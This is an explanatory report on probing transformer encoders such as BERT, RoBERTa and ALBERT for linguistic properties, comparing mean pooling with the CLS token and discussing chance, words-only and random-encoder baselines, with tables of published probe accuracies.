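# Mean pooling, the CLS token and random-weight baselines in probing transformer encoders

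## What a sentence probe measures

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal vectors of a neural network to find out what they reveal about the input. In work on language, the network is often an encoder, which turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a sequence of vectors. The researcher picks a property of the sentence, such as the tense of its main verb, and trains the probe to predict it from the vectors alone. If the probe does well on new sentences, researchers usually conclude that the encoder has learned something about tense.

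A good score alone is not enough to support that conclusion. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines an experiment that ends with a performance of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. We can't tell without knowing what else could have produced the score.

### One vector per token, at every layer

The best-known encoder in this literature is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google. BERT splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. Each token starts as a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. BERT adds a second vector that depends on the token's position and a third that marks which sentence of a pair the token belongs to. The sum passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token by mixing in the vectors of the other tokens, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves.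 A layer's output vector for "bank" can therefore differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans.

The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers at each layer, so a sentence of ten tokens gives ten vectors per layer. BERT also puts a special classification token, [CLS], in front of every input, and that token gets a vector at each layer too. Newer encoders keep the same scheme at other sizes. ModernBERT, which Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) presented as a replacement for BERT, has 22 or 28 layers and 768 or 1,024 numbers per token.

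Training sets the weights in all these layers. BERT's training hides some of the tokens and adjusts the weights until the network predicts them well. It also trains the network to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source text. Nobody supplies verb tenses or parse trees during training, which is why a successful probe is interesting. If the vectors make tense easy to predict, the encoder may have picked up tense as a by-product of predicting words.

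### Training and testing the probe

Before training the probe, the researcher freezes the encoder, holding all its weights fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and they keep the probe's training from changing the network. Fine-tuning, by contrast, lets the encoder's weights change along with the classifier's. A high score after fine-tuning therefore shows that the encoder can be taught the task, but not what its vectors held beforehand.

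Tense is a property of a sentence, while the encoder supplies vectors for tokens. So the researcher needs a pooling rule, meaning any rule that turns the token vectors into one vector. Averaging them is one such rule, and taking the vector of the [CLS] token is another. Call the result h. A linear probe then computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a table of weights with one row per class and b holds one extra number per class. Each class gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. This is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

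A probe with a hidden layer puts another step in between:

p = softmax(W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

Here σ is a fixed curved function applied to each number, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. This extra step lets the probe respond to combinations of numbers. Suppose a sentence is in the past tense exactly when two particular numbers in h have the same sign. No weighted sum of the two can separate past from present, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The hidden layer also makes the probe much larger. For a vector of 768 numbers and two classes, the linear probe has 1,538 adjustable numbers, and a probe with 200 hidden units has 154,202.

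In either case, the researcher trains the probe on one set of labelled sentences, uses a second set to choose settings such as the size of the hidden layer, and reports accuracy on a third set not used in either step.

### Ten tasks for a sentence vector

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, built the tasks that this report uses as its standard example. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and labelled their grammar with an automatic parser. Each task has 100,000 training sentences, 10,000 for choosing settings and 10,000 for testing. The original study used recurrent and convolutional encoders, since BERT appeared later that year. The tasks need only one vector per sentence, so they apply to any encoder.

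The table gives two chance baselines, the scores available without looking at the sentence. One is the accuracy of guessing among equally common classes. The other is the majority vote that Conneau and colleagues report, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. The last column is their estimate of the best reasonable score. All figures are percentages.

| Task | What the probe must predict | Classes | Equal-class chance | Majority vote | Estimated ceiling |
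|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Which of six ranges the word count falls in | 6 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 100 |
| Word content | Which one of 1,000 listed words the sentence contains | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Tree depth | Longest path from the root of the parse tree to a leaf | 8 | 12.5 | 17.9 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | Sequence of phrases directly under the sentence node | 20 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 84.0 |
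| Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 98.0 |
| Tense | Whether the main verb is past or present | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | Whether the main subject is singular or plural | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 88.0 |
| Object number | Whether the direct object is singular or plural | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 86.5 |
| Odd man out | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 81.2 |
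| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 85.0 |

The two chance columns differ for length, word content and tree depth, although they should agree if every set has equal numbers in each class, as Conneau and colleagues say. For tree depth, the paper lists eight depths, from 5 to 12, but the label list in Hugging Face's *Linguistic Probing Benchmark from SentEval*, a repackaged copy of the data, stops at 11. Below, "chance" means the majority-vote figure.

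The slides that Conneau and colleagues showed with the paper include examples of the tasks. In the bigram-shift task, "This new was information" should be labelled as having two words swapped. In the subject-number task, "The hobbits waited patiently" should be labelled plural. In the top-constituents task, "Slowly he lowered his head toward mine" has an adverb phrase, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Coordination inversion swaps the two clauses of a sentence, as in "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories". The word order within each clause is unchanged, and only the flow of ideas is off.

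The ceilings should be treated with some caution. Those for the grammatical labels come from one linguistically trained author, who checked 200 sentences per task and counted how often the parser was right. A probe can beat such a ceiling by reproducing the parser's habitual mistakes. Conneau and colleagues suspect that this happened with encoders they trained to output parse trees, which scored above 85 per cent on tense.

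### Where a score of 85 per cent comes from

Suppose a probe correctly identifies the tense of 85 per cent of sentences. The score could come from skewed labels, from information already plain in the input words, from the probe's own learning, or from structure that the encoder acquired in training. Usually it comes from a mixture of these.

Skewed labels are the easiest to rule out. If 85 per cent of the test sentences were in the past tense, a probe that always predicted "past" would score 85 per cent without any information about the sentences. The ten tasks avoid this by using balanced classes, but many other datasets do not. On MPQA, an opinion dataset that the same paper uses for a different comparison, chance is 68.8 per cent.

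Information in the words is harder to keep out. Conneau and colleagues made sure that no verb that carries the tense label in the training sentences does so in the test sentences, so the probe cannot simply memorise a list of past-tense main verbs. Yet a classifier with no encoder, which sees only which words occur, weighted by how distinctive they are, still reaches 77.7 per cent on tense. It succeeds because in 95.2 per cent of the tense test sentences, the tense of the main verb is also the most common tense in the sentence, so the other verbs indicate the answer. The same classifier gets 68.9 per cent on subject number, 64.0 on object number and 97.8 on word content, which tests only which words are present.

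*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) probes language models for moral distinctions at successive stages of training. On its compositional dataset, the probe must beat a words-only classifier by at least 10 percentage points.

The probe also has adjustable weights of its own and, in these tasks, 100,000 labelled examples to learn from. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) states the usual worry, that a large probe may "learn the task" itself. In the extreme case, a classifier memorises its training data. Alain and Bengio cite evidence that very large networks can fit random labels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and say probe measurements would be meaningless in that situation. Testing on new sentences guards against plain memorising, but not against a probe that learns a working rule the encoder did nothing to prepare.

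The results of Conneau and colleagues show how much the form of the probe can matter. On the same vectors from a recurrent encoder trained to translate English into French, a linear probe got 45.7 per cent on tree depth and a probe with a hidden layer got 51.7. On subject number the gap was only about two points. The two scores on tree depth don't show whether the vectors held the extra information in a form that a linear probe could not reach or the larger probe did part of the parsing itself.

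Measuring how much information about tense the vectors contain, without a probe, would not avoid the problem, because a frozen encoder cannot add information about a sentence that was not in the sentence. Alain and Bengio explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If Y is computed from X, and Z from Y, then Z can carry no more information about X than Y does. Each layer can therefore only keep or lose the information it receives, but it can make that information easier to use. They illustrate the difference in ease of use with a photograph of a lion and a dump of the raw file. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the photograph. A probe score measures something like this ease of use, for a classifier of a given kind with a given amount of training data.

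Of the four sources, only structure acquired in training supports the usual claim. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) make a well-known claim of this kind in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, where they report surface features in BERT's bottom layers, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top. By using "learn" in the title, they attribute this structure to training. But label skew, telltale words and a capable probe could each produce high scores on an encoder that had learned nothing. Even when training does explain a score, Belinkov notes that the probe shows only that the vectors make a property available, not whether the encoder uses it for its own predictions. A low score is even weaker evidence, because another probe might have found the property.

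### Two choices that decide how the score reads

One choice is the pooling rule. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), a linear probe computes θᵀ Agg(A), where A is the table of token vectors, Agg is the pooling rule and θ is the list of weights that the probe learns. The probe cannot use anything that Agg discards, so changing Agg changes what the researcher is testing, even with the same encoder, layer and labels. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) treats the token average and the [CLS] vector as two distinct representations of a sentence for this reason. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that BERT's final [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning, so a poor score on that vector may be weak evidence about the other tokens.

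The other choice is what to compare the probe's accuracy with. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the consensus in the field is that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. The tense example shows how much the choice of control matters. The probe's 85 per cent accuracy is 35 points above chance and 7.3 points above the words-only classifier, but it is below the 89.1 per cent reached by a plain average of ready-made word vectors, which uses no sentence encoder.

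None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training the encoder. The natural control is a random encoder, which has the same architecture but untrained weights. The researcher applies the same pooling rule to it and trains the same kind of probe on the same labels. A random encoder can beat chance. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports that linear probes had a median accuracy of 0.653 on an untrained language model, where shuffled labels gave 0.50, and at least 0.998 after training. A gap that wide leaves little doubt that training mattered. How much an 85 per cent score on tense shows about training depends on the random encoder's score, which in turn depends on how the researcher pools its vectors.

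## How averaging and the CLS token summarise a sentence

Mean pooling adds up a sentence's token vectors and divides by the number of tokens. If the sentence has n tokens with vectors t₁ to tₙ, the pooled vector is

h = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n

CLS pooling sets h = c, where c is the vector of the [CLS] token at the chosen layer. Two other rules are common. Max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension across all tokens. Last-token pooling takes the vector of the final token, which suits models that process text from left to right, because only the final token in those models can draw on the whole text.

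All of these rules greatly reduce the data. A 20-token sentence has 15,360 numbers at each layer of the smaller BERT, and the probe gets either 768 of them or some combination of them.

### A linear probe on an average

With two classes, only the difference between a linear probe's class scores matters, so we can write a single score, w · h + b, and let a positive value mean "past tense". Here w · h is the sum of the numbers in h, weighted by w. Putting the average in place of h gives

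w · h + b = w · (t₁ + … + tₙ)/n + b = [(w · t₁ + b) + … + (w · tₙ + b)] / n

The last step works because multiplying by w before or after adding up the token vectors gives the same result, and because b is the average of n copies of itself. So the probe's score on the average token vector equals the average of its scores on the individual tokens. With more than two classes, the same holds for each class score.

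This example uses the sentence "She smiled and left", made-up two-number vectors, and a probe with w = (2, 1) and b = −1.

| Token | Vector | Token's score |
|---|---|---|
| She | (0, 1) | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| smiled | (3, 0) | 6 + 0 − 1 = 5 |
| and | (−1, 1) | −2 + 1 − 1 = −2 |
| left | (2, 2) | 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 |

The four scores average 2. The four vectors average to (1, 1), and the probe's score for that average vector is 2 + 1 − 1, which is also 2.

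The identity applies to scores before the softmax, so the sentence's probability is usually not the average of the tokens' probabilities. It also fails for a probe with a hidden layer, because applying a nonlinear function to an average differs from averaging its outputs.

Mean pooling gives every token in a sentence the same weight, 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. A single informative word therefore has a weight of 1/5 in a five-word sentence and 1/28 in the longest sentences of the ten standard tasks. But scores can differ in size, so one token with a very high score can outweigh several with mildly negative scores.

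### Why tense survives averaging and word order does not

Conneau and colleagues averaged ready-made fastText word vectors. Each vector has 300 numbers, and a word has the same vector in every sentence. On tense, a probe with a hidden layer reaches 89.1 per cent from these averages. A linear probe, the kind the identity describes, reaches 87.8 per cent.

An average doesn't mark which verb is the main one, but a probe can still reach this score because the main verb nearly always shares its tense with most of the verbs in the sentence. The same clue helps the words-only classifier. A linear probe can give past-tense verbs positive scores, present-tense verbs negative scores and other words scores near zero, so the average is positive when most of the verbs are in the past tense. Such a probe would probably fail on "She says he smiled and left", where the main verb is in the present and the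 other two are in the past, but sentences like this are rare in the test set.

Fixed word vectors have an advantage over a classifier that cannot use verbs absent from its training data. Word vectors reflect features such as tense and number, as Conneau and colleagues note, so a probe can score an unfamiliar past-tense verb much as it scores familiar ones.

Majorities explain less of the result for grammatical number. The subject has the same number as most of the nouns in only 75.9 per cent of the test sentences, yet the linear probe is right on 81.9 per cent, so it must be doing more than counting singular and plural nouns. It may give large scores to words such as "he" and "they", which are nearly always subjects, but the study does not test this.

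With either kind of probe, averaged fastText vectors score 50.8 per cent on bigram shift, the task of detecting swapped words, where chance is 50. "What are you doing out there?" and "What you are doing out there?" contain the same words, so their word vectors have the same average and no probe could separate them. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, make the same point with "dog chased human" and "human chased dog". A classifier that uses pairs of neighbouring words scores 63.8 per cent, so the text does contain clues to the swap.

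Averaging loses word order when each word has a fixed vector. In BERT, the vector for "are" depends on the surrounding tokens and their positions, so a swap can change the token vectors and their average. The identity still holds. Averaging adds no evidence of a swap, so if a linear probe on averaged BERT vectors detects one, the individual token vectors must already contain that evidence.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) traced how much each input token contributes to each later vector in BERT. They found strong mixing, mostly among nearby tokens. A token's own input contributes less with each layer but typically remains the largest single contribution. An average of BERT's vectors is therefore likely to keep much of what an average of plain word vectors contains, so a high score on tense could arise in the same way as with fastText.

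### Length after dividing by n

Averaged word vectors carry some information about sentence length, even though dividing by n seems to remove it. If we wrote the same words twice, the sum would double and the average would stay the same. Adi, Kermany and colleagues therefore did not expect averaged vectors to reveal length at all, but in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) they report accuracies of 45 to 65 per cent against a baseline of 20 per cent. Conneau and colleagues get 54.8 per cent with a linear probe on averaged fastText vectors and 66.6 per cent with a probe that has a hidden layer.

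Longer sentences usually add different words rather than repeat the same ones, so the average of their word vectors can reflect their length. Most sentences end in one full stop or question mark, which makes up a smaller share of the average as the sentence gets longer. A linear probe can pick up that share. The average also tends to lie closer to the overall mean of the word vectors when a sentence has many varied words. If the words were independent draws, the typical distance would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of words. This distance is not a weighted sum, so it would help a probe with a hidden layer more than a linear probe, which fits the 12-point gap between the two.

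BERT has a more direct source of length information in its position vectors. If eᵢ is a token's embedding, pᵢ its position vector and s the segment vector, which is the same for every token of a single sentence, then the average input is

(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n + (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n + s

The middle term depends only on n. If one number in each position vector were the position itself (1, 2, 3 and so on), its average would be (n + 1)/2, and a linear probe could recover the length from it. BERT learns its position vectors, and they need not contain such a number, but their averages for different lengths will almost certainly differ. The same is true of randomly drawn position vectors. BERT rescales each token's sum before the first layer, so the three terms do not stay perfectly separate, but this does not erase the length signal.

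Adding position vectors to the word embeddings does not by itself make the average depend on word order, because swapping two words changes neither the sum of the embeddings nor the sum of the position vectors. Order can affect the average only after a later step combines a word with its position by something other than simple addition, as the rescaling and the attention layers do.

### How the network computes the CLS vector

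The [CLS] token always comes first, so its embedding, position vector, segment vector and resulting starting vector are the same for every sentence. A probe trained on this starting vector could only give the same answer for every sentence. Any information the [CLS] vector later contains about a sentence comes from the other tokens.

It gets there through attention. Each layer of the smaller BERT has 12 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the same calculation with different weights. A head computes three vectors of 64 numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update [CLS], the head compares the query q of [CLS] with the key kⱼ of every token j, including [CLS] itself, and turns the results into weights:

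aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √64) / [exp(q · k₁ / √64) + exp(q · k₂ / √64) + …]

The weights a₁, a₂, … are positive and add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … .

So the [CLS] token also depends on averaging, but with unequal weights. Suppose the value vectors for "She smiled and left" were those in the table above, and the head gave the four words weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, and the special tokens zero. The output would be (2.1, 0.6), compared with (1, 1) for the plain average. The probe's score in the example would be 3.8 instead of 2, because "smiled" now has more than half the weight.

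The layer then combines the outputs of the 12 heads and adds the result to the previous [CLS] vector to form the residual sum. After a rescaling step, a small feed-forward network transforms the [CLS] vector without using the other tokens' vectors. The layer adds the network's output to the vector the network received and rescales again. Because of these additions, the constant starting vector and the contributions of earlier layers can persist into later layers.

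In the first layer, the [CLS] token's query is the same for every sentence because its starting vector is the same. The strength of each token's match with this query depends only on the token's word and position. After one layer, the [CLS] vector therefore depends on the sentence only through weighted averages of the separate inputs. If all the matches were equally strong, as they nearly are in some untrained networks, each would be an unweighted average.

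The second layer repeats the calculation with new learned weights. The CLS token's query now depends on the sentence, and the other tokens' vectors have changed too, since each now includes information from other tokens. If the lower layers have produced vectors that distinguish the main verb from other verbs, an attention head can give the main verb most of the weight. Mean pooling at the same layer cannot do this, because it always weights every token equally. Each later layer of BERT has its own learned weights, while ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, uses the same ones in every layer.

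Brunner and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about using attention weights to identify which tokens [CLS] summarises. First, from the second layer on, each vector already mixes information from several tokens, so the weight on the position of "smiled" is not weight on that word alone. Second, they prove that when a sequence has more tokens than a head's value vectors have dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output. In BERT this applies to sequences of more than 64 tokens, and most sentences in the standard tasks are shorter than that.

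### What trains the CLS vector

Attention allows [CLS] to collect almost any information from a sentence, but what it collects depends on training. BERT's main task, predicting hidden words, uses the final vectors of the hidden tokens and not the final [CLS] vector. This task can shape [CLS] in lower layers, where other tokens draw on it, but it does not directly train the final [CLS] vector to describe the sentence.

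BERT's final [CLS] vector is trained directly through next-sentence prediction. BERT receives two stretches of text. Half the time the second followed the first, and half the time it comes from elsewhere in the corpus. The [CLS] vector passes through one extra layer and then a two-way classifier. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes these together as a classifier with one hidden layer. Devlin and colleagues report 97 to 98 per cent accuracy on this task.

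Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, suspected that the task was too easy. A random second passage usually has a different topic, so a network can succeed by comparing topics without judging whether one passage leads into the other. They proposed sentence-order prediction instead. The network again sees two consecutive passages, but in half the cases they are in the wrong order. Both orders have the same topic, so comparing topics is no help. The researchers trained the same ALBERT architecture with each task and with neither, and tested all three versions on both tasks:

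| Sentence task in training | Accuracy on next sentence (%) | Accuracy on sentence order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Next-sentence prediction | 90.5 | 52.0 |
| Sentence-order prediction | 78.9 | 86.5 |

A network trained on next-sentence prediction did no better than chance at judging the order of two passages, and Lan and colleagues conclude that the task models only topic shift. BERT's [CLS] vector was trained on this task, so to do well it had to reflect whether two passages match in topic. The tense of the main verb or a pair of swapped words hardly matters for that. Probing studies also give BERT one sentence at a time, so there is no second passage to compare. The vector may still contain other information, because training does not penalise it, but training does not make that information easy to extract.

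ALBERT's [CLS] vector has to reflect clues about which passage came first. These might include linking words, pronouns that refer back, or changes of tense, so there is more reason to expect the vector to contain grammatical information.

RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, has no sentence-level training task. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) dropped next-sentence prediction after finding that results on other tasks stayed the same or improved slightly without it. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows logically from another, was 84.0 per cent with the task and 84.7 without it. Devlin and colleagues had found that removing the task made results worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the earlier comparison may have removed the task but still fed the network pairs of passages. However, all these scores come after fine-tuning, which can train the model to summarise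 the sentence in the [CLS] vector even if pretraining did not. A probe uses the frozen RoBERTa, which no training task has required to summarise the sentence in its final start-token vector.

*DeCLUTR* (Giorgi, Nitski and colleagues, 2020) offers only limited evidence that pretraining on sentence tasks makes [CLS] a good summary. It compared the frozen [CLS] vectors of BERT and ALBERT, which were pretrained on such tasks, with those of RoBERTa, which was not. On the ten probing tasks, where one would look for grammatical information, BERT averaged 69.6 per cent, ALBERT 69.9 and RoBERTa 66.9. On a broader set of tasks such as sentiment and similarity, RoBERTa led with 68.5, against 63.5 for BERT and 58.8 for ALBERT. The models also differ in size and training text, so the lead of about three points on the probing tasks may have another cause.

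Using the final [CLS] vector to represent the sentence remains a standard way to build classifiers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it this way but notes that other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful information that the vector lacks.

### Choices that papers often leave unstated

"We used mean pooling" can describe several different calculations. Software usually processes sentences in batches and fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. A careful average leaves these out by giving each token a mask value mᵢ, which is 1 for real tokens and 0 for padding:

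h = (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

Without the mask, the pooled vector changes with the amount of padding, which depends on the longest sentence in the batch. If every sentence is padded to one fixed length, the amount of padding reveals the sentence's length.

Special tokens raise a similar problem. Besides [CLS], BERT adds a separator token, [SEP], after the sentence. If both are included in the average, they make up two sevenths of it for a five-token sentence and one fifteenth for a 28-token sentence. In the lowest layers their vectors vary little between sentences, so their share of the average is another clue to sentence length. A word that BERT splits into three pieces counts three times in the average. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius cite work in which removing punctuation, word pieces and the most frequent tokens before averaging gave better sentence vectors.

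Researchers also need to state which layer they use. Some take the last layer, while others average the first and last. "First layer" can mean the input embeddings or the output of the first attention layer. At the input embeddings, mean pooling gives a plain average of word vectors, and the [CLS] vector is the same for every sentence. After the first attention layer, the average includes some context and the [CLS] vector depends on the sentence.

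"The [CLS] vector" of BERT can mean the vector before or after an extra layer trained only for next-sentence prediction. That layer multiplies the vector by a table of weights and maps each result into the range from −1 to 1, so it cannot add information about the sentence. Sancheti, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Less Mature is More Adaptable for Sentence-level Language Modeling*, found that the vector from before the extra layer did better on all their probing benchmarks. The choice can matter even more with RoBERTa, whose training includes no sentence task that could train such a layer. Software that attaches one anyway has to fill it with random weights, so the probe receives the trained encoder's output only after an untrained layer has altered it.

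## How much the pooling rule changes scores on trained encoders

On trained encoders, averaging the token vectors usually gives a higher probe score than taking the [CLS] vector. The difference depends on the task, the layer and the encoder's training. In one layer-by-layer comparison on BERT, it ranged from 4 points in favor of [CLS] to 31 points in favor of averaging.

### Three encoders on the standard tasks

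Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, trained 390 linear probes on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT before and after fine-tuning. They used three of the ten standard tasks: bigram shift, odd man out and coordination inversion. At every layer they compared the [CLS] vector with the mean of all token vectors. RoBERTa's first token has a different name but plays the same role.

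Before fine-tuning, mean pooling scored higher than the [CLS] vector on all three tasks. On coordination inversion, where the probe must detect swapped clauses, the lead was small for BERT and ALBERT. RoBERTa's [CLS] vector did much worse than theirs, yet with mean pooling RoBERTa beat both. Mosbach and colleagues attribute this to RoBERTa's lack of a sentence-level training task. Its token vectors evidently contained the information, but its [CLS] vector did not contain it in a form that a linear probe could use.

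Giorgi and colleagues, whose [CLS] scores appear earlier, also tried mean pooling and found the same pattern. The table shows the scores under both rules, on the ten probing tasks and on their broader set of tasks.

| Encoder | Probing tasks, [CLS] | Probing tasks, mean | Broader tasks, [CLS] | Broader tasks, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.57 | 73.37 | 63.53 | 71.98 |
| ALBERT | 69.88 | 74.83 | 58.75 | 69.39 |
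| RoBERTa | 66.92 | 74.59 | 68.53 | 72.84 |

The pooling rule changes how the encoders rank on the probing tasks. RoBERTa comes last with [CLS] but scores more than a point above BERT with mean pooling. The difference lies in where RoBERTa stores grammatical information, so a researcher who used only [CLS] might wrongly conclude that it had learned less grammar.

[CLS] fares worse on the broader tasks. GloVe and fastText, two sets of pretrained word vectors, score 66.05 and 68.75 on these tasks without using word order. All three encoders fall below fastText when [CLS] represents the sentence, and BERT and ALBERT also fall below GloVe. This doesn't happen on the probing average, where the word vectors reach only about 63.

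### The gap from layer to layer

The most detailed figures for BERT come from Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*. They studied which tokens a probe relies on, and chose mean pooling partly because it matched or beat [CLS] in most layers. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy with mean pooling, then with [CLS]. The [CLS] figures are the mean-pooling figures minus the differences the paper reports, so rounding may put them off by a point.

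| Layer | Sentence length | Bigram shift | Tense | Object number | Coordination inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 / 88 | 57 / 50 | 87 / 82 | 82 / 75 | 55 / 53 |
| 3 | 89 / 77 | 84 / 65 | 88 / 86 | 84 / 78 | 60 / 58 |
| 5 | 81 / 57 | 88 / 81 | 89 / 89 | 86 / 81 | 66 / 63 |
| 7 | 70 / 39 | 91 / 83 | 89 / 89 | 86 / 81 | 74 / 74 |
| 10 | 49 / 32 | 91 / 87 | 89 / 89 | 84 / 80 | 74 / 78 |
| 12 | 44 / 25 | 89 / 87 | 89 / 89 | 83 / 78 | 72 / 75 |

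The pooling rule hardly affects scores on tense, but it changes scores on bigram shift a great deal, especially in the lower layers. The [CLS] vector scores at chance after the first layer, which makes sense because at that point it has only taken weighted averages of the separate inputs. Mean pooling reaches 84 per cent at layer 3, and [CLS] does not get there until layer 8. So a claim about the layer at which BERT starts to represent word order depends on the pooling rule. Jawahar and colleagues used [CLS] vectors for their well-known account of surface, syntactic and semantic layers.

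The sentence-length column needs some care. Mohebbi and colleagues changed the task, so that the probe estimates the exact number of words and counts as right only if its rounded estimate is correct. Their average also leaves out [CLS] but keeps the separator token, [SEP], at the end of the sentence. This turns out to matter. To find out which tokens the probe relied on, they computed a score for each token:

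sᵢ = (∂p/∂h) · tᵢ

p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer, h is the average vector and tᵢ is the vector of token i. The first factor measures how p responds to small changes in h, and the product measures how far token i pushes p up or down. For sentence length, the probe's estimate replaces p. In the higher layers, [SEP] and the full stop contributed most to the length estimates. Their vectors still reflected their position in the sentence, which is nearly the same as its length, while the vectors of words such as "the" and "and" had lost most of that information. Some of the 31-point lead at layer 7 may therefore come from including [SEP], and averaging over the words alone might give a smaller lead.

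[CLS] scores higher than mean pooling on only one task, coordination inversion, where it leads by 1 to 4 points from layer 8 upwards. Mohebbi and colleagues compared each token's vector before and after swapping the two clauses, and found that the vector of the linking word ("and" or "but") changed a lot while the others hardly changed. That might favour [CLS], which can give the linking word more weight than an average does. But mean pooling leads on bigram shift, where the evidence is also concentrated in a few tokens, the swapped words.

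BERT's next-sentence training might also explain [CLS]'s small lead on coordination inversion, which is the closest of the ten tasks to judging whether one passage follows another. But Lan and colleagues found that next-sentence training taught a network almost nothing about the order of two passages. The lead seems to be real, at least for BERT, because a later study also found it in a multilingual version of BERT, which scored 0.649 with [CLS] and 0.623 with the average.

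### What fine-tuning does to the gap

Fine-tuning usually attaches a classifier to the final [CLS] vector, so it trains that vector directly. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders on several tasks and then probed them again. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive or negative (SST-2). The table shows the resulting change in bigram-shift accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

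| Encoder | After CoLA, [CLS] | After CoLA, mean | After SST-2, [CLS] | After SST-2, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

Training on grammatical acceptability narrows the gap between the two pooling rules by about three points. Swapped words often make a sentence ungrammatical, so encoding swaps in the [CLS] vector helps with this task. Training on sentiment, where encoding swaps doesn't help, widens the gap by one to two and a half points. The changes are mostly smaller in layers 0 to 6.

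The CoLA result is doubtful evidence that fine-tuning taught the encoders about word order, because the scores rise with [CLS] but hardly rise with mean pooling. Mosbach and colleagues also note that fine-tuning rarely lifts a [CLS] score above what the original encoder reached with mean pooling. More likely, the token vectors already held most of the information, and fine-tuning moved some of it into [CLS].

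They tested this reading by looking at attention in RoBERTa. For each head, they measured how evenly the [CLS] token spreads its attention, using the entropy

H = −(a₁ log a₁ + a₂ log a₂ + …)

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the attention weights. H is zero if all the weight is on one token and highest if every token gets the same weight. After fine-tuning on CoLA through [CLS], the entropy rose a lot in the last three layers. When they fine-tuned through the average of the tokens instead, it changed little and even fell in the last layer. So fine-tuning through [CLS] taught that token to draw on more of the sentence, which brings it somewhat closer to an average.

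### One randomly chosen token

*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* adds a third way to represent a sentence, which is to use the vector of one token picked at random. This tests how far the encoder has spread information about the sentence across its tokens. For example, a random token would reliably reveal the tense of the main verb only if the vectors of the other words contained it too.

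The identity for linear probes makes this more precise. If J is a token position picked at random, then the expected score is

E[w · t_J + b] = w · h + b

A random token's score therefore equals the average vector's score on average, but it varies from token to token. In the earlier example, "She smiled and left", the average score correctly indicates the past tense, but a random token would give a positive score only half the time. The more the token scores differ, the more accuracy a random token loses. In practice, the researcher trains a separate probe on the random tokens, whose weights can suit single tokens better.

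The study applied linear probes to four encoders. Its "BERT" is multilingual BERT, and its "RoBERTa" is XLM-RoBERTa. The others are DeBERTa, which treats a token's content and position separately in its attention, and ELECTRA, which was trained to detect tokens that another network had replaced. The tasks came from FlashHolmes, a collection of 216 that includes the ten standard probing tasks. The table shows average scores for the FlashHolmes tasks on morphology (word forms) and on syntax.

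| Encoder | Morphology: mean | Morphology: [CLS] | Morphology: random token | Syntax: mean | Syntax: [CLS] | Syntax: random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.559 | 0.752 | 0.705 | 0.577 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.667 | 0.339 | 0.521 | 0.723 | 0.435 | 0.547 |
| DeBERTa | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.652 | 0.795 | 0.622 | 0.596 |
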